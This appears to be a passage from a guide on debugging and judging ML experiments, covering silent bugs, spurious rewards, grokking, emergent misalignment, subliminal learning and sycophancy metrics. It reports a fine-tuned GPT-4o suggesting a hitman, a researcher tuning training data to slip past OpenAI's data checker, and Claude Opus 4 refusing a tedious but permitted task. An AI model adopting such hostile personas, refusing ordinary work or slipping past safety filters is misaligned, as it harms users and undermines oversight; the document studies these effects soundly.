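Gao's 80% is a rough figure, but a simple example shows how it could arise. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments and 20 of them contain a serious bug. Bugs often produce extreme numbers, so 8 of those 20 give a shocking result. Large real effects are rare, so only 2 of the 80 sound experiments do. Bugs then account for 8 of the 10 shocking results (80%), but only 12 of the 90 ordinary ones (13%). In a new area where large effects are more common, and 8 of the 80 sound experiments give shocking results, half of the shocking results are real.

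Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a check should change these odds:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a check is the chance that a real effect passes it divided by the chance that a bug passes it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a surprising result is a bug, so the odds that the effect is real are 1 to 4. A colleague then rewrites the experiment from scratch. If real effects reappear in such rewrites 90% of the time and effects caused by bugs reappear 10% of the time, the ratio is 9. A pass raises the odds to 9 to 4, or a 69% chance that the effect is real. Passing a second check with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 45 to 4, or 92%. If the effect had not reappeared in the rewrite, the chance that it was real would have dropped from 20% to below 3%.

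Multiplying the ratios is valid only if bugs that survive one check are no more likely than other bugs to survive the next. The colleague's rewrite also has to be independent. Suppose half of all bugs are in the data file, and the colleague uses the same file. Those bugs will reappear as often as real effects do, so bugs pass 50% of the time overall, and a pass raises the chance of a real effect only to 31%. Rerunning the old code with the same data and seed has a ratio of 1, because a bug is as likely to pass as a real effect.

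### What each check catches

Most of the usual checks take minutes, and a team can run them before asking anyone to rewrite the code.

| Check | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss before training | It is about ln(K) for K equally likely classes | A wrong loss formula or bad starting weights |
| Train on two examples | The loss falls almost to zero | Inputs and labels out of step, or weights that don't update |
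| Remove the input | The score drops to that of a guess | The answer is leaking in some other way |
| Shuffle the training labels | The score on correctly labelled test data is no better than chance | Test answers in the training data, or a scoring error |
| Change the seed | The result stays similar | A lucky run |
| Score a known model | It gets its known score | A fault in the test |
| Have someone else rewrite the code | The result reappears | A bug in one of the two versions |

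The expected starting loss follows from the formula. An untrained network should give each of K classes a probability of 1/K, so the loss is −ln(1/K) = ln(K), which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments would start at about 10.8. The chatbot was already trained on language, so a starting loss near 10.8 would suggest that the code had failed to load its weights.

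For the two-example test, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* also recommends plotting the labels next to the predictions to confirm that they match exactly. The test can't catch wrong labels, because a network can memorise those too. The same essay describes a check for information leaking between examples. The programmer picks one example, computes how much each input in the batch affects its output, and confirms that only its own input does. Applied to the positions in a text, the same check can expose an off-by-one error that gives a model access to the word it is supposed to predict.

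Karpathy also advises keeping the random seed fixed. This helps during debugging, because any difference between two runs must then come from the code. The advice to change the seed applies once the code works, to check whether the result was luck.

A good way to check an evaluation is to run it on a model whose performance is already known. *Training neural networks*, a set of university slides on debugging, lists three common mistakes in running a trained model: not loading the weights, not switching the network from training mode to test mode, and preparing the inputs wrongly. All three usually make the score too low, so the model appears weak. A model can also score very low because it refuses to do the task. *My most common advice for junior researchers* describes how Claude Opus 4 scored zero when asked to write out every step of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its answer showed knowledge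 of the algorithm, but it refused to write out the steps because they were too tedious.

The chatbot team starts with this check. They run the untrained model through the new test, expecting the usual 40%, and get 4%. Someone reads the conversations and finds that the new test script drops the user's objection from nine in ten conversations. After they fix the script, the untrained model is back at 40% and the trained one is at 20%, so the training worked about as well as they had expected.

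### Bugs behind ordinary-looking numbers

That bug was easy to find because 2% looked absurd. By contrast, one of the best-documented silent bugs in language model training affected gradient accumulation, a way to save memory. A computer that can't hold 32 examples at once can process them in four groups of eight, add up the adjustments, and then change the weights once. The result should be exactly the same as with one batch of 32, as muellerzr (2024) explains in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, but in most training frameworks it was different.

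The code averaged the loss incorrectly. It should have divided the total penalty by the total number of words, but it averaged each group separately and then averaged those averages. Suppose one group has 10 words with a mean penalty of 3, and another has 90 words with a mean penalty of 1. The correct loss is (30 + 90)/100, or 1.2, but the faulty code computes (3 + 1)/2, or 2. It also gives each word in the short group nine times as much influence on the weights as a word in the long group.

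Unsloth, a company that makes training software, reports in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) that one researcher noticed the problem in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth reproduced it by splitting batches of 16 examples in different ways, and more splitting always gave a higher loss. A popular theory was that rounding errors were the cause, but more precise arithmetic didn't help. When Unsloth removed the division by the number of words, all the loss curves matched, which showed that the division was at fault. Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every text has the same total penalty, whatever its length. If the long group in the example had been the harder one, the faulty loss would have been too low.

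Hugging Face announced a correction to its widely used Transformers library a day after Unsloth's report. In *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), the company said the issue had been in the library "for some time". Training had still worked, but somewhat differently from what users intended. A developer with the username mmathew23 later corrected a related error in Unsloth's software. With a newer version of Transformers, the code divided the loss by the number of groups twice for some models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3.

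Scoring code has silent bugs too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the programs that mark language models' answers during training. In one audit it cites, a mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. The audit also tested four setups of widely used checkers on correct answers written differently from the key, such as 0.5 for 1/2. The strictest setup accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%, so two teams could give the same model very different scores without either seeing an error message.

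Research code probably contains more bugs than commercial software, because few researchers test it formally. Unlike Hugging Face's and Unsloth's code, it also usually lacks many users who can compare results. Reiter (2025) says in *do a sanity check on your experiments* that even well-tested commercial code has at least one bug per 100 lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line evaluation script would contain at least ten. Reiter worked on ReproHum, a project that repeats published evaluations of language systems, and says the team could detect many errors by looking for oddities in the results. In one case, two systems had identical scores.

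### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

A shocking result can also survive a search for bugs and still not mean what it seems to mean. In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics by the Chinese company Alibaba, with reinforcement learning. In the standard method, the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

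(reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Shao's team kept the method but replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The May figures come from *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors. The June figures come from the paper.

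| What earned the reward | Gain, May 2025 | Gain, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training question | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Any answer in the required box | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| Chance | 15.8 | 21.4 |

Random rewards overtook the box reward between the May and June versions, so small differences in the table mean little. But in both versions, rewards that contained no information about the answers produced most of the gain that correct rewards did.

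The team then trained eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen models also improved with most of the rewards, including those for wrong answers. Llama models, from Meta, and OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse without useful rewards. Two methods that other groups had published for training with little supervision also worked consistently on Qwen but often failed on other models. Anyone who had tested only Qwen could have concluded that almost any reward improves a model's mathematics.

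Shao's team suspected that training was bringing out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code to work through problems, though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with code and for those without, an increase in that share from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score by about 8 points, and an increase to 100% would have raised it by 11.5. The model gained 21.4 points, so something else must have improved as well.

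It is also unclear why rewarding answers at random would favour code. Code is more common, so it earns more random rewards, but it also receives more random zeros. Because the formula subtracts the group's mean, the average advantage is zero for every kind of answer. The team's explanation is clipping, a limit in the training algorithm that stops a word's probability from rising by more than, say, 20% in one update. A word with a probability of 0.05 hits the limit at 0.06. For a word at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never applies. Over many random updates, common choices gain probability relative to rare ones. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025) report that without clipping, random rewards gave little or no improvement on average.

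### What other researchers found

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also found that training with random rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score, so a bug in one team's code can't explain the result. They then tried a version of the remove-the-input check, giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and answered only 2% correctly. This difference means the model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems before.

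Wu and colleagues next generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these, but random rewards didn't. They conclude that leaked test questions were the main cause of the original gains. However, the comparison changes the task as well as removing the leak, because long sums are different from the competition problems in MATH-500. Shao's results on the 2025 AIME competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, are a closer match. The weak and spurious rewards changed AIME scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and one question is worth 3.3 points.

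A weak baseline also explains much of the gain. Chandak and colleagues had pointed out that the model's starting score was far below what others measured. Shao's slides show that adding meaningless placeholder text ("lorem ipsum") to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as the random rewards did. Wu's team similarly found that training mostly brought the model up to the score it already got without the official chat format. This is compatible with leaked questions, because the model may have memorized many of the answers and the original prompt may have kept it from giving them.

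In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. They also got gains from random rewards on a Llama model and on QwQ, and argue that leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. The Llama result matters more because QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memory as the explanation and proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can help whenever the starting model can already do the task with the information in its prompt. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

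The calculation with Bayes' rule allowed only two possibilities, a bug or a real effect, and this case fits neither. The number was real, and a second team reproduced it, but it didn't show that random rewards teach mathematics. A researcher who has reproduced a number to test the code still needs other models, new test questions and a better baseline to test the conclusion.

The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a routine control, much like shuffling labels. If the chatbot team used reinforcement learning, it could train one copy of the model with its real score as the reward and another with random rewards. If the flip rate fell from 40% to 20% with the real score and to 23% with random rewards, the team would know that the real score accounted for little of the drop.

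### Bugs that nobody looks for

Gao's rule covers shocking results, but in the count at the start of this section, 12 of the 20 bugs were behind ordinary ones. A team that investigates only its ten shocking results can find at most 8 bugs. The gradient accumulation error lasted for years partly because it produced believable numbers. One reader who replied to Gao's advice had connected a model's attention mechanism incorrectly in several experiments and concluded that attention didn't matter much.

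Researchers also tend to look harder for bugs in results they don't like. Suppose 20 of 100 experiments contain a bug, and each bug moves the result by 10 points, half of them upwards and half downwards. Without any checking, the errors cancel out on average. If the team investigates every disappointing result and fixes what it finds, it removes the ten bugs that lower its results and keeps the ten that raise them. Its results are then 1 point too good on average. Fewer results are wrong than before, but the literature built from them is more biased.

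The physicist Saul Perlmutter and the social psychologist Robert MacCoun described the motives behind this in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. The motives include supporting one's own theory, refuting a competitor, being first, and avoiding "odd" results, according to Inside Higher Ed. The last one also hinders discovery, because a researcher who keeps debugging until the odd result disappears may remove a real effect.

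A written prediction helps because it sets in advance which results count as surprising. If the chatbot team writes down that it expects a flip rate between 15% and 25%, a result of 12% calls for the same investigation as one of 28%. Without the prediction, the team would probably accept the 12% as good luck. Predicting intermediate values, such as the starting loss, can also catch bugs that leave the final number in the expected range.

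Equal checking means running the same checks whatever the result. Running every check on every experiment would take too long, so the team can automate the quick ones and save the independent rewrite for results that it plans to publish or that decide its next step. It should also fully check a few ordinary results chosen at random. If two out of ten have serious bugs, the rest of the ordinary results need checking too.

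### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Blind analysis goes further by keeping researchers from knowing which results they would like to change. In an interview with Stanford News (2015), MacCoun explains that a computer holds the true results but shows them with added noise, a hidden shift or scrambled labels. The analysts make all their decisions using this altered version before they see the real results. They can do more analysis afterwards, but they have to report it as "post-blind" and therefore less credible. Researchers in parts of particle physics and cosmology already consider the method essential. It differs from a double-blind medical trial, which hides who is getting the treatment from patients and doctors.

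Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that the procedure needs at least two people, one to hide the data and one to analyse them. In the chatbot project, one member could mix the conversations from the untrained and trained models and remove the labels. Another would then decide how to count vague replies, such as "You may have a point, but I'd still say Canberra", and which broken conversations to exclude. If 40 of the 800 conversations are vague, counting them differently can move the flip rate by 5 points. Someone who knew that the rate was 32% and the team's limit was 30% would find it hard to decide fairly.

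Removing the labels won't work perfectly if the trained model has a recognisable style. For the final comparison, the colleague can instead add a secret number between −10 and 10 to the measured improvement. If the analyst sees an improvement of 13 points, they know only that the true figure is between 3 and 23.

MacCoun and Perlmutter anticipated objections that blinding is too hard and hinders discovery. MacCoun replies that Perlmutter's group found that blinding made them more creative and their work more fun. This is one enthusiastic group's experience, and MacCoun himself wants researchers to test the benefits and drawbacks of blinding as they would those of any other treatment. Medical researchers also worried that a blinded team might not notice that patients were in danger. MacCoun answers that a separate monitoring team can look at the real data.

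Machine learning has a milder version of that problem, because a hidden shift can disguise an absurd result that would have exposed a bug. The chatbot team might never have questioned its 2% if a secret number had turned it into 9%. Before hiding any results, the team should check the test on the untrained model, whose score it already knows. If the real result looks impossible when the colleague reveals it, the team can go back to debugging, as long as it reports both the original result and the corrected one.

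## Following anomalies that turn out to be real

If Gao's rule of thumb is right, about one in five shocking results is not a bug. Several well-known findings about neural networks first looked like mistakes or a waste of computer time.

### A training run that nobody stopped

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network of about 400,000 weights on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network trained on half of the possible division problems. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps it had made almost no progress on the unseen half. Most researchers would have concluded that it had memorised its examples and stopped the run much earlier. By a million steps, it was also getting almost all the unseen problems right. The team called this delayed learning grokking.

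Someone does appear to have left a training run on by accident. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) quotes the team's leader, Alethea Power, who told a conference that they got lucky, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful". A colleague had gone on holiday without stopping the training, and automatic tests revealed the jump in accuracy. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that two members of the team left experiments running for days instead of hours and found the result when they came back. The accounts differ on who noticed, but both describe the long run as unintended. The paper's main text doesn't mention the accident.

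The jump to perfect test accuracy came too late to be explained by leaked test answers, which can also cause a sudden jump. A network that had the test problems in its training set would have memorised them along with the rest, not 100,000 steps later. The team also found the delay with other operations and training settings, and repeated each experiment with at least three random seeds. The delay depended on the amount of data. In one task, when the network saw between 25% and 30% of the problems, each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to learn the rule by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

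### How the network learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a similar network had learned. Theirs added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the possible pairs. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. For numbers a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

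cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) because a single value can barely distinguish some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. If all five terms count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores 1.4.

The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

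Nanda and colleagues then looked for the frequencies in earlier versions of the network. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorised its examples and didn't use the frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers to the training problems, so it was coming to rely on them. Its test score hardly moved during those steps. After that, the memorised answers faded and the test score shot up, so the apparently sudden jump followed thousands of steps of gradual change. The researchers attribute the fading to weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it.

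Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity. *Grokking*'s most dramatic run, however, used no weight decay at all, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that in its mathematical model the delay can occur without it. Where weight decay is present, it clearly affects the timing. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts a delay proportional to

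(1/ηλ) × log(size of memorising weights / size of final weights),

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and size means the sum of the squared weights. This is the version for the simplest training algorithm. Halving the weight decay should then double the delay, and 293 training runs fitted the predicted pattern well.

The rotation method isn't universal. When researchers at MIT trained many networks on this kind of arithmetic, about 40% learned it or a close variant, according to Quanta Magazine, and the team couldn't decipher what the rest had learned. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and made it disappear on arithmetic-like tasks.

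### Adversarial examples and double descent

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. They had expected a good classifier to give nearly identical images the same label. The same altered images often fooled networks with other designs and networks trained on different images, so a fault in one network couldn't explain the errors. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on altered images with the wrong labels, and it still did well on ordinary images. The alterations therefore contained patterns that help predict the label, although people can't see them.

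Double descent contradicted the textbooks more directly. Statisticians expected a model's errors on new data to fall as the model grew, then rise once it was big enough to fit the noise in its training data. In 2018, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found models whose errors fell, rose and then fell again as the models grew. A year later, Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models for longer. Belkin thinks bigger models do better because they have more ways to fit the data, and so a better chance of finding a smooth fit.

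A real anomaly can lose much of its significance even if nobody finds a bug. The statistician Alicia Curth and her colleagues accept the curves but dispute the conclusion drawn from them. They told MIT Technology Review that the number of weights is a poor measure of a model's complexity, and that the textbook account may hold with a better one.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

The best-documented recent case began as a leftover experiment. In autumn 2024, Jan Betley and colleagues were studying whether models can describe behaviour they have been trained to show. They wanted to train a model on data from the "sleeper agents" project to write code with security holes, then test whether it could describe that behaviour. OpenAI's automatic checker rejected the training file. Betley recounts in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that he later had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each example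 looked and searched for the highest cut-off at which the checker would accept the file.

While trying out the trained model, he asked how aligned it was with human values. Its self-rating was much lower than the original model's. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, but it refused. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and got an openly hostile answer after some attempts.

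Betley lists several points at which the team could have missed the effect. It is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter checker that left fewer examples would probably have hidden it. The final version of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so ten attempts would have had a 40% chance of producing even one.

Owain Evans, who supervised the project, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that he was "pretty skeptical" at first. Heavy training on a narrow task can damage a model so that it answers everything else randomly, and some random answers will look malicious. The team therefore had a second model score each answer for coherence and harm, and excluded the incoherent ones.

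*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, after training on a narrow task, gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the trained GPT-4o suggested hiring a hitman. The team called the effect emergent misalignment and used control models to narrow down its cause.

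| Control | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Train on secure code instead | No similar misalignment | Any narrow training on code does this |
| Train the model to comply with harmful requests | It complies, but shows no similar misalignment | The training only removed safeguards |
| Keep the insecure code, but have users ask for it, for example for teaching | No similar misalignment | Insecure code is harmful training data in itself |

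The last control is the most informative because the assistant writes the same code in both cases and only its apparent motive changes, from deceiving a user to helping one.

The team also tested whether other researchers would have expected the result by asking people, before revealing it, to predict what such training would do. Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the people they asked did not expect it. He called this a "little survey", so it is only a rough measure of how surprised the field was. But asking beforehand was sensible, because many people find a result obvious once they have heard it.

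### Explanations and objections

One commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, objected that the large percentages came from hand-picked questions, or from asking for answers in a code format that resembled the training data. On an open model, the rate was only 4% to 6%. Betley and colleagues themselves found that the format matters. But other groups have since reached rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, so the effect doesn't depend on code.

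*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a rival explanation. It reports that the insecure model's answers sounded much more human than GPT-4o's, as if the training had removed a filter and exposed the ordinary range of opinion on the internet. One of the 2026 experiments counts against this. Betley's team used a model that had never been trained to be a polite assistant, and so had no such filter to lose. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The exact rates are doubtful, because this model answers everything in code, and insecure code is hard to tell apart from a malicious answer.

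The leading explanation is that the model infers a malicious intention behind the examples and applies it elsewhere. That would fit the finding that larger models usually show the effect more strongly. Work from 2025 suggests a possible mechanism inside the network. Using sparse autoencoders, one group found a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthens and that becomes active on unrelated questions. Others reduced the misalignment by suppressing certain directions in the model's internal activity. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they don't explain why training strengthens a general persona when a narrow habit would have been enough. Betley and colleagues say that many aspects remain unresolved.

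The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also examines whether the misalignment was another case of grokking. It reports that removing weight decay made no difference and that the effect levelled off after one pass through the data, whereas grokking usually takes many passes.

### An effect that depends on how the model learns

Subliminal learning is a more recent anomaly, and researchers still disagree about what it means. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student were built from the same base model.

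Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect and looked for its limits. LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is their width, and α sets the size of the correction. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 correction has only 64,000.

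In one experiment, the trait was a love of wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, and the rank-32 student's figure fell to 13% when they tested it without the prompt used in training.

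Nief and colleagues found the effect with more animals than the original study had. They object to its scope, though the word "artifact" may suggest that Cloud's team made a mistake. LoRA is common, so the effect could still matter in practice. Cloud's team also saw it in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't say how its training service works.

### What these anomalies had in common

| Anomaly | It survived a change of | Its strength varied with | What removed it |
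|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Seed, task, network | Amount of training data, weight decay | Enough training data |
| Emergent misalignment | Seed, model family, dataset | Model size, number of examples | Users who ask for insecure code |
| Subliminal learning | Model, trait, research group | LoRA rank | Training all the weights |

An effect that appears and disappears as one quantity changes is easier to study, but that dependence alone doesn't show it is real. The gradient accumulation bug passed the same tests: it varied with the number of groups in a batch, a fix removed it, and it appeared in most training frameworks.

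The bug is different because correcting a line of arithmetic that was wrong by the programmers' own standards removed it. In the insecure-code experiment, the decisive control changed what users asked for but kept the code in the answers the same. It is hard to think of a software error that would be affected by that change.

### How much time an anomaly deserves

The chatbot team trained its model only on disputes about facts. Suppose someone notices that the model also resists harmless requests. When asked to shorten an email it has written, it defends the original in 3 of 20 attempts. The team thinks there is a 20% chance that this is a real effect of the training. A full study would take 60 hours, and the team would consider a real finding worth 200 hours of work. Starting the study at once would be a mistake, because the expected gain is 40 hours and the study would take 60.

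A quick check changes this. Let p be the chance that the effect is real, V its value if real and F the cost of the full study. If real effects pass the check with probability s and false ones with probability f, it is worth running when its cost is less than

p × s × (V − F) − (1 − p) × f × F.

The first part is the gain from real effects that pass, and the second is the time lost on false ones. Suppose the team repeats the requests with both the trained and untrained models, and that 90% of real effects and 20% of false ones pass. The formula gives 15.6 hours, well above the one hour the check takes. If the effect passes, its chance of being real rises to 53%, which justifies an eight-hour check with rewritten code and a new seed. Suppose 90% of the remaining real effects and 10% of the remaining false ones pass this second check. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such anomalies.

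| Stage | Hours for each anomaly that reaches it | Real effects left afterwards | False ones left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Compare with the untrained model | 1 | 180 | 160 |
| Rewrite and retrain | 8 | 162 | 16 |
| Full study | 60 | 162 | 16 |

The procedure takes 14,400 hours and produces findings worth 32,400 hours, a net gain of 18 hours per anomaly. The rule is therefore to run the quickest informative check first and put in more hours only as the odds of a real finding improve. If the finding were worth only 50 hours to the team, even certainty of getting it wouldn't justify the study, and the team should write the anomaly down and move on.

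With both checks available, the one-hour comparison is worth running whenever the chance of a real effect is above about 3.5%. Even an unlikely effect is worth an hour of checking if the possible finding is valuable enough. Betley's question about human values was even easier to justify because it took only a few seconds to type.

The chance that an anomaly is real, p, is hard to estimate because nobody keeps a public record of the anomalies that researchers chased for a week and then dropped. We can't tell from the cases in this section whether p is usually 20% or 2%, or how many real effects people overlooked. Betley suspects that others have come very close to interesting results and missed them. A team can at least collect its own figures by recording each anomaly, the estimated odds that it is real, the hours spent and the outcome. If only one of its first 50 anomalies turns out to be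 real, the team should usually stop spending an hour on the next one unless the finding would be worth far more than 200 hours.

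## Judging progress when no metric measures safety

The chatbot team has used the flip rate for almost every decision so far, including which prompt to keep, whether training beats the prompt, and when to give up. Much of the advice depends on having such a number. Researchers have to score both versions to tell whether a method beats a baseline or improves with iteration. Failing fast helps only if a low score means the idea is bad, and if the score measures the wrong thing, faster iteration makes the model worse sooner.

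### What shared benchmarks made possible

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Research groups can use one to compare their methods without coordinating, and another group can combine the small improvements they find. Wei writes in *Successful language model evals* that benchmarks are incentives for the research community, and that deciding which one to optimise is a key part of a team leader's job. He thinks a successful benchmark must have at least 1,000 examples and few mistakes, be easy to run, and produce a single number as its result. He can't think of a great benchmark that doesn't produce a single number.

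In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei writes that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". He expects AI to solve any solvable problem within a few years if people agree on what a good solution is, can check many solutions quickly, and can rank them by quality. The check must also match the solution's actual quality as closely as possible. An answer key does this for a mathematics problem, but safety researchers often have nothing comparable.

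### When a flip rate of zero is a bad result

While drafting its abstract, the team realised that a low flip rate can mean the model keeps its answers even when they are wrong. The team therefore also measures how many wrong answers the model corrects, which changes how the methods rank.

The table compares four versions of the chatbot that each first answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The last two columns show how the number of correct answers changes after users object. Users supply the correct answer when the chatbot is wrong and only express doubt when it is right.

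| Version | Flip rate | Corrections accepted | Change if users object to every answer | Change if users object to 100 right and all 200 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 75% | −170 | +110 |
| Prompted | 22% | 60% | −56 | +98 |
| Trained | 20% | 74% | −12 | +128 |
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The stubborn model has the best flip rate and the untrained one has the worst. If users object mostly to wrong answers, the stubborn model ranks last and the untrained one beats the prompted one, because the prompt preserves 18 right answers but prevents 30 corrections. If users object to everything, the stubborn model ranks first. Even with both measures, the team can't rank the four versions without knowing how often users are right when they object.

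Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for this. If a is the share of challenged answers that were right, k the flip rate and c the correction rate, accuracy on those answers changes by

(1 − a)c − ak,

so objections help on balance when a is below c/(c + k). For the trained chatbot, that limit is 0.74/0.94, or 79%, which is why it loses slightly when users challenge every answer and 80% of those answers are right.

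Lee tested small open models on multiple-choice questions by telling them their answer didn't seem right and asking whether they were sure. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (words or word fragments) in reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers (the flip rate) and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The short replies had the better flip rate, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points with them, which could have been chance, and rose by 5.7 points with the long ones. Lee also changed the model's internal activity to make it keep its answers. When the model had no room to reason before answering, this change cut its flip rate from 6.1% to zero, but also cut its correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%.

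Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, yet Opus 5 adopted only 27% even when they came from a credible source such as a textbook, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Much of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy was therefore reluctance to change its answer, regardless of who suggested it. System prompts warning against sycophancy made models less responsive to credible sources as well as to users.

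Training can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that models should be selective about when they yield. They measure yielding to pressure separately from updating on evidence.

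### Goodhart's law and construct validity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Design*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies this to benchmarks. Once a developer's reputation, funding or regulatory standing depends on a score, the developer has a strong incentive to work on the score instead of the broader ability.

The same thing can happen to a team that isn't trying to cheat. Suppose its agents try 150 training variants, and one variant produces a model that never changes its answer. If the team picks the model with the lowest flip rate, it will pick that one. Rescoring on fresh questions, the earlier remedy for lucky winners, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model's flip rate really is zero and would still be zero on 2,000 new questions.

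The team's problem is construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities, such as personality, that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from Cronbach and Meehl's original 1955 account. Tests of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different qualities should agree less (discriminant validity). The flip rate fails the second check if it ranks models in much the same order as a test of stubbornness.

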